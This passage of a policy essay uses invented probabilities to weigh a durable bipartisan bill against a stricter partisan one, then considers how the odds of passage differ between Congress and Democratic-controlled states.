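A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a bipartisan bill has a 20 percent chance of passing and would last ten years, while a stricter bill from one party has a 40 percent chance and would last four. The bipartisan bill gives 2.0 expected years of protection (0.2 × 10) and the partisan bill gives 1.6 (0.4 × 4). If each year under the stricter law is worth one and a half times as much, the partisan bill's total rises to 2.4, which is more than the bipartisan bill's 2.0. If nearly all the danger also comes in the next four years, the bipartisan law's last six years add little, and its total falls to about 0.8 (0.2 × 4).

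Of these numbers, the chance of passing varies most from place to place. Trump can veto any bill in Congress that only Democrats support until January 2029, so the 40 percent should be close to zero for federal law. It could be much higher than 40 percent in a state where Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers. Advocates could therefore reasonably seek Republican partners in Washington while relying on Democratic majorities in the states, but the state campaigns could make those partners harder to find. One way to reduce that risk may be to do what Democrats did in Illinois, where they amended their bill to meet the concerns of Republicans whose votes they did not need.
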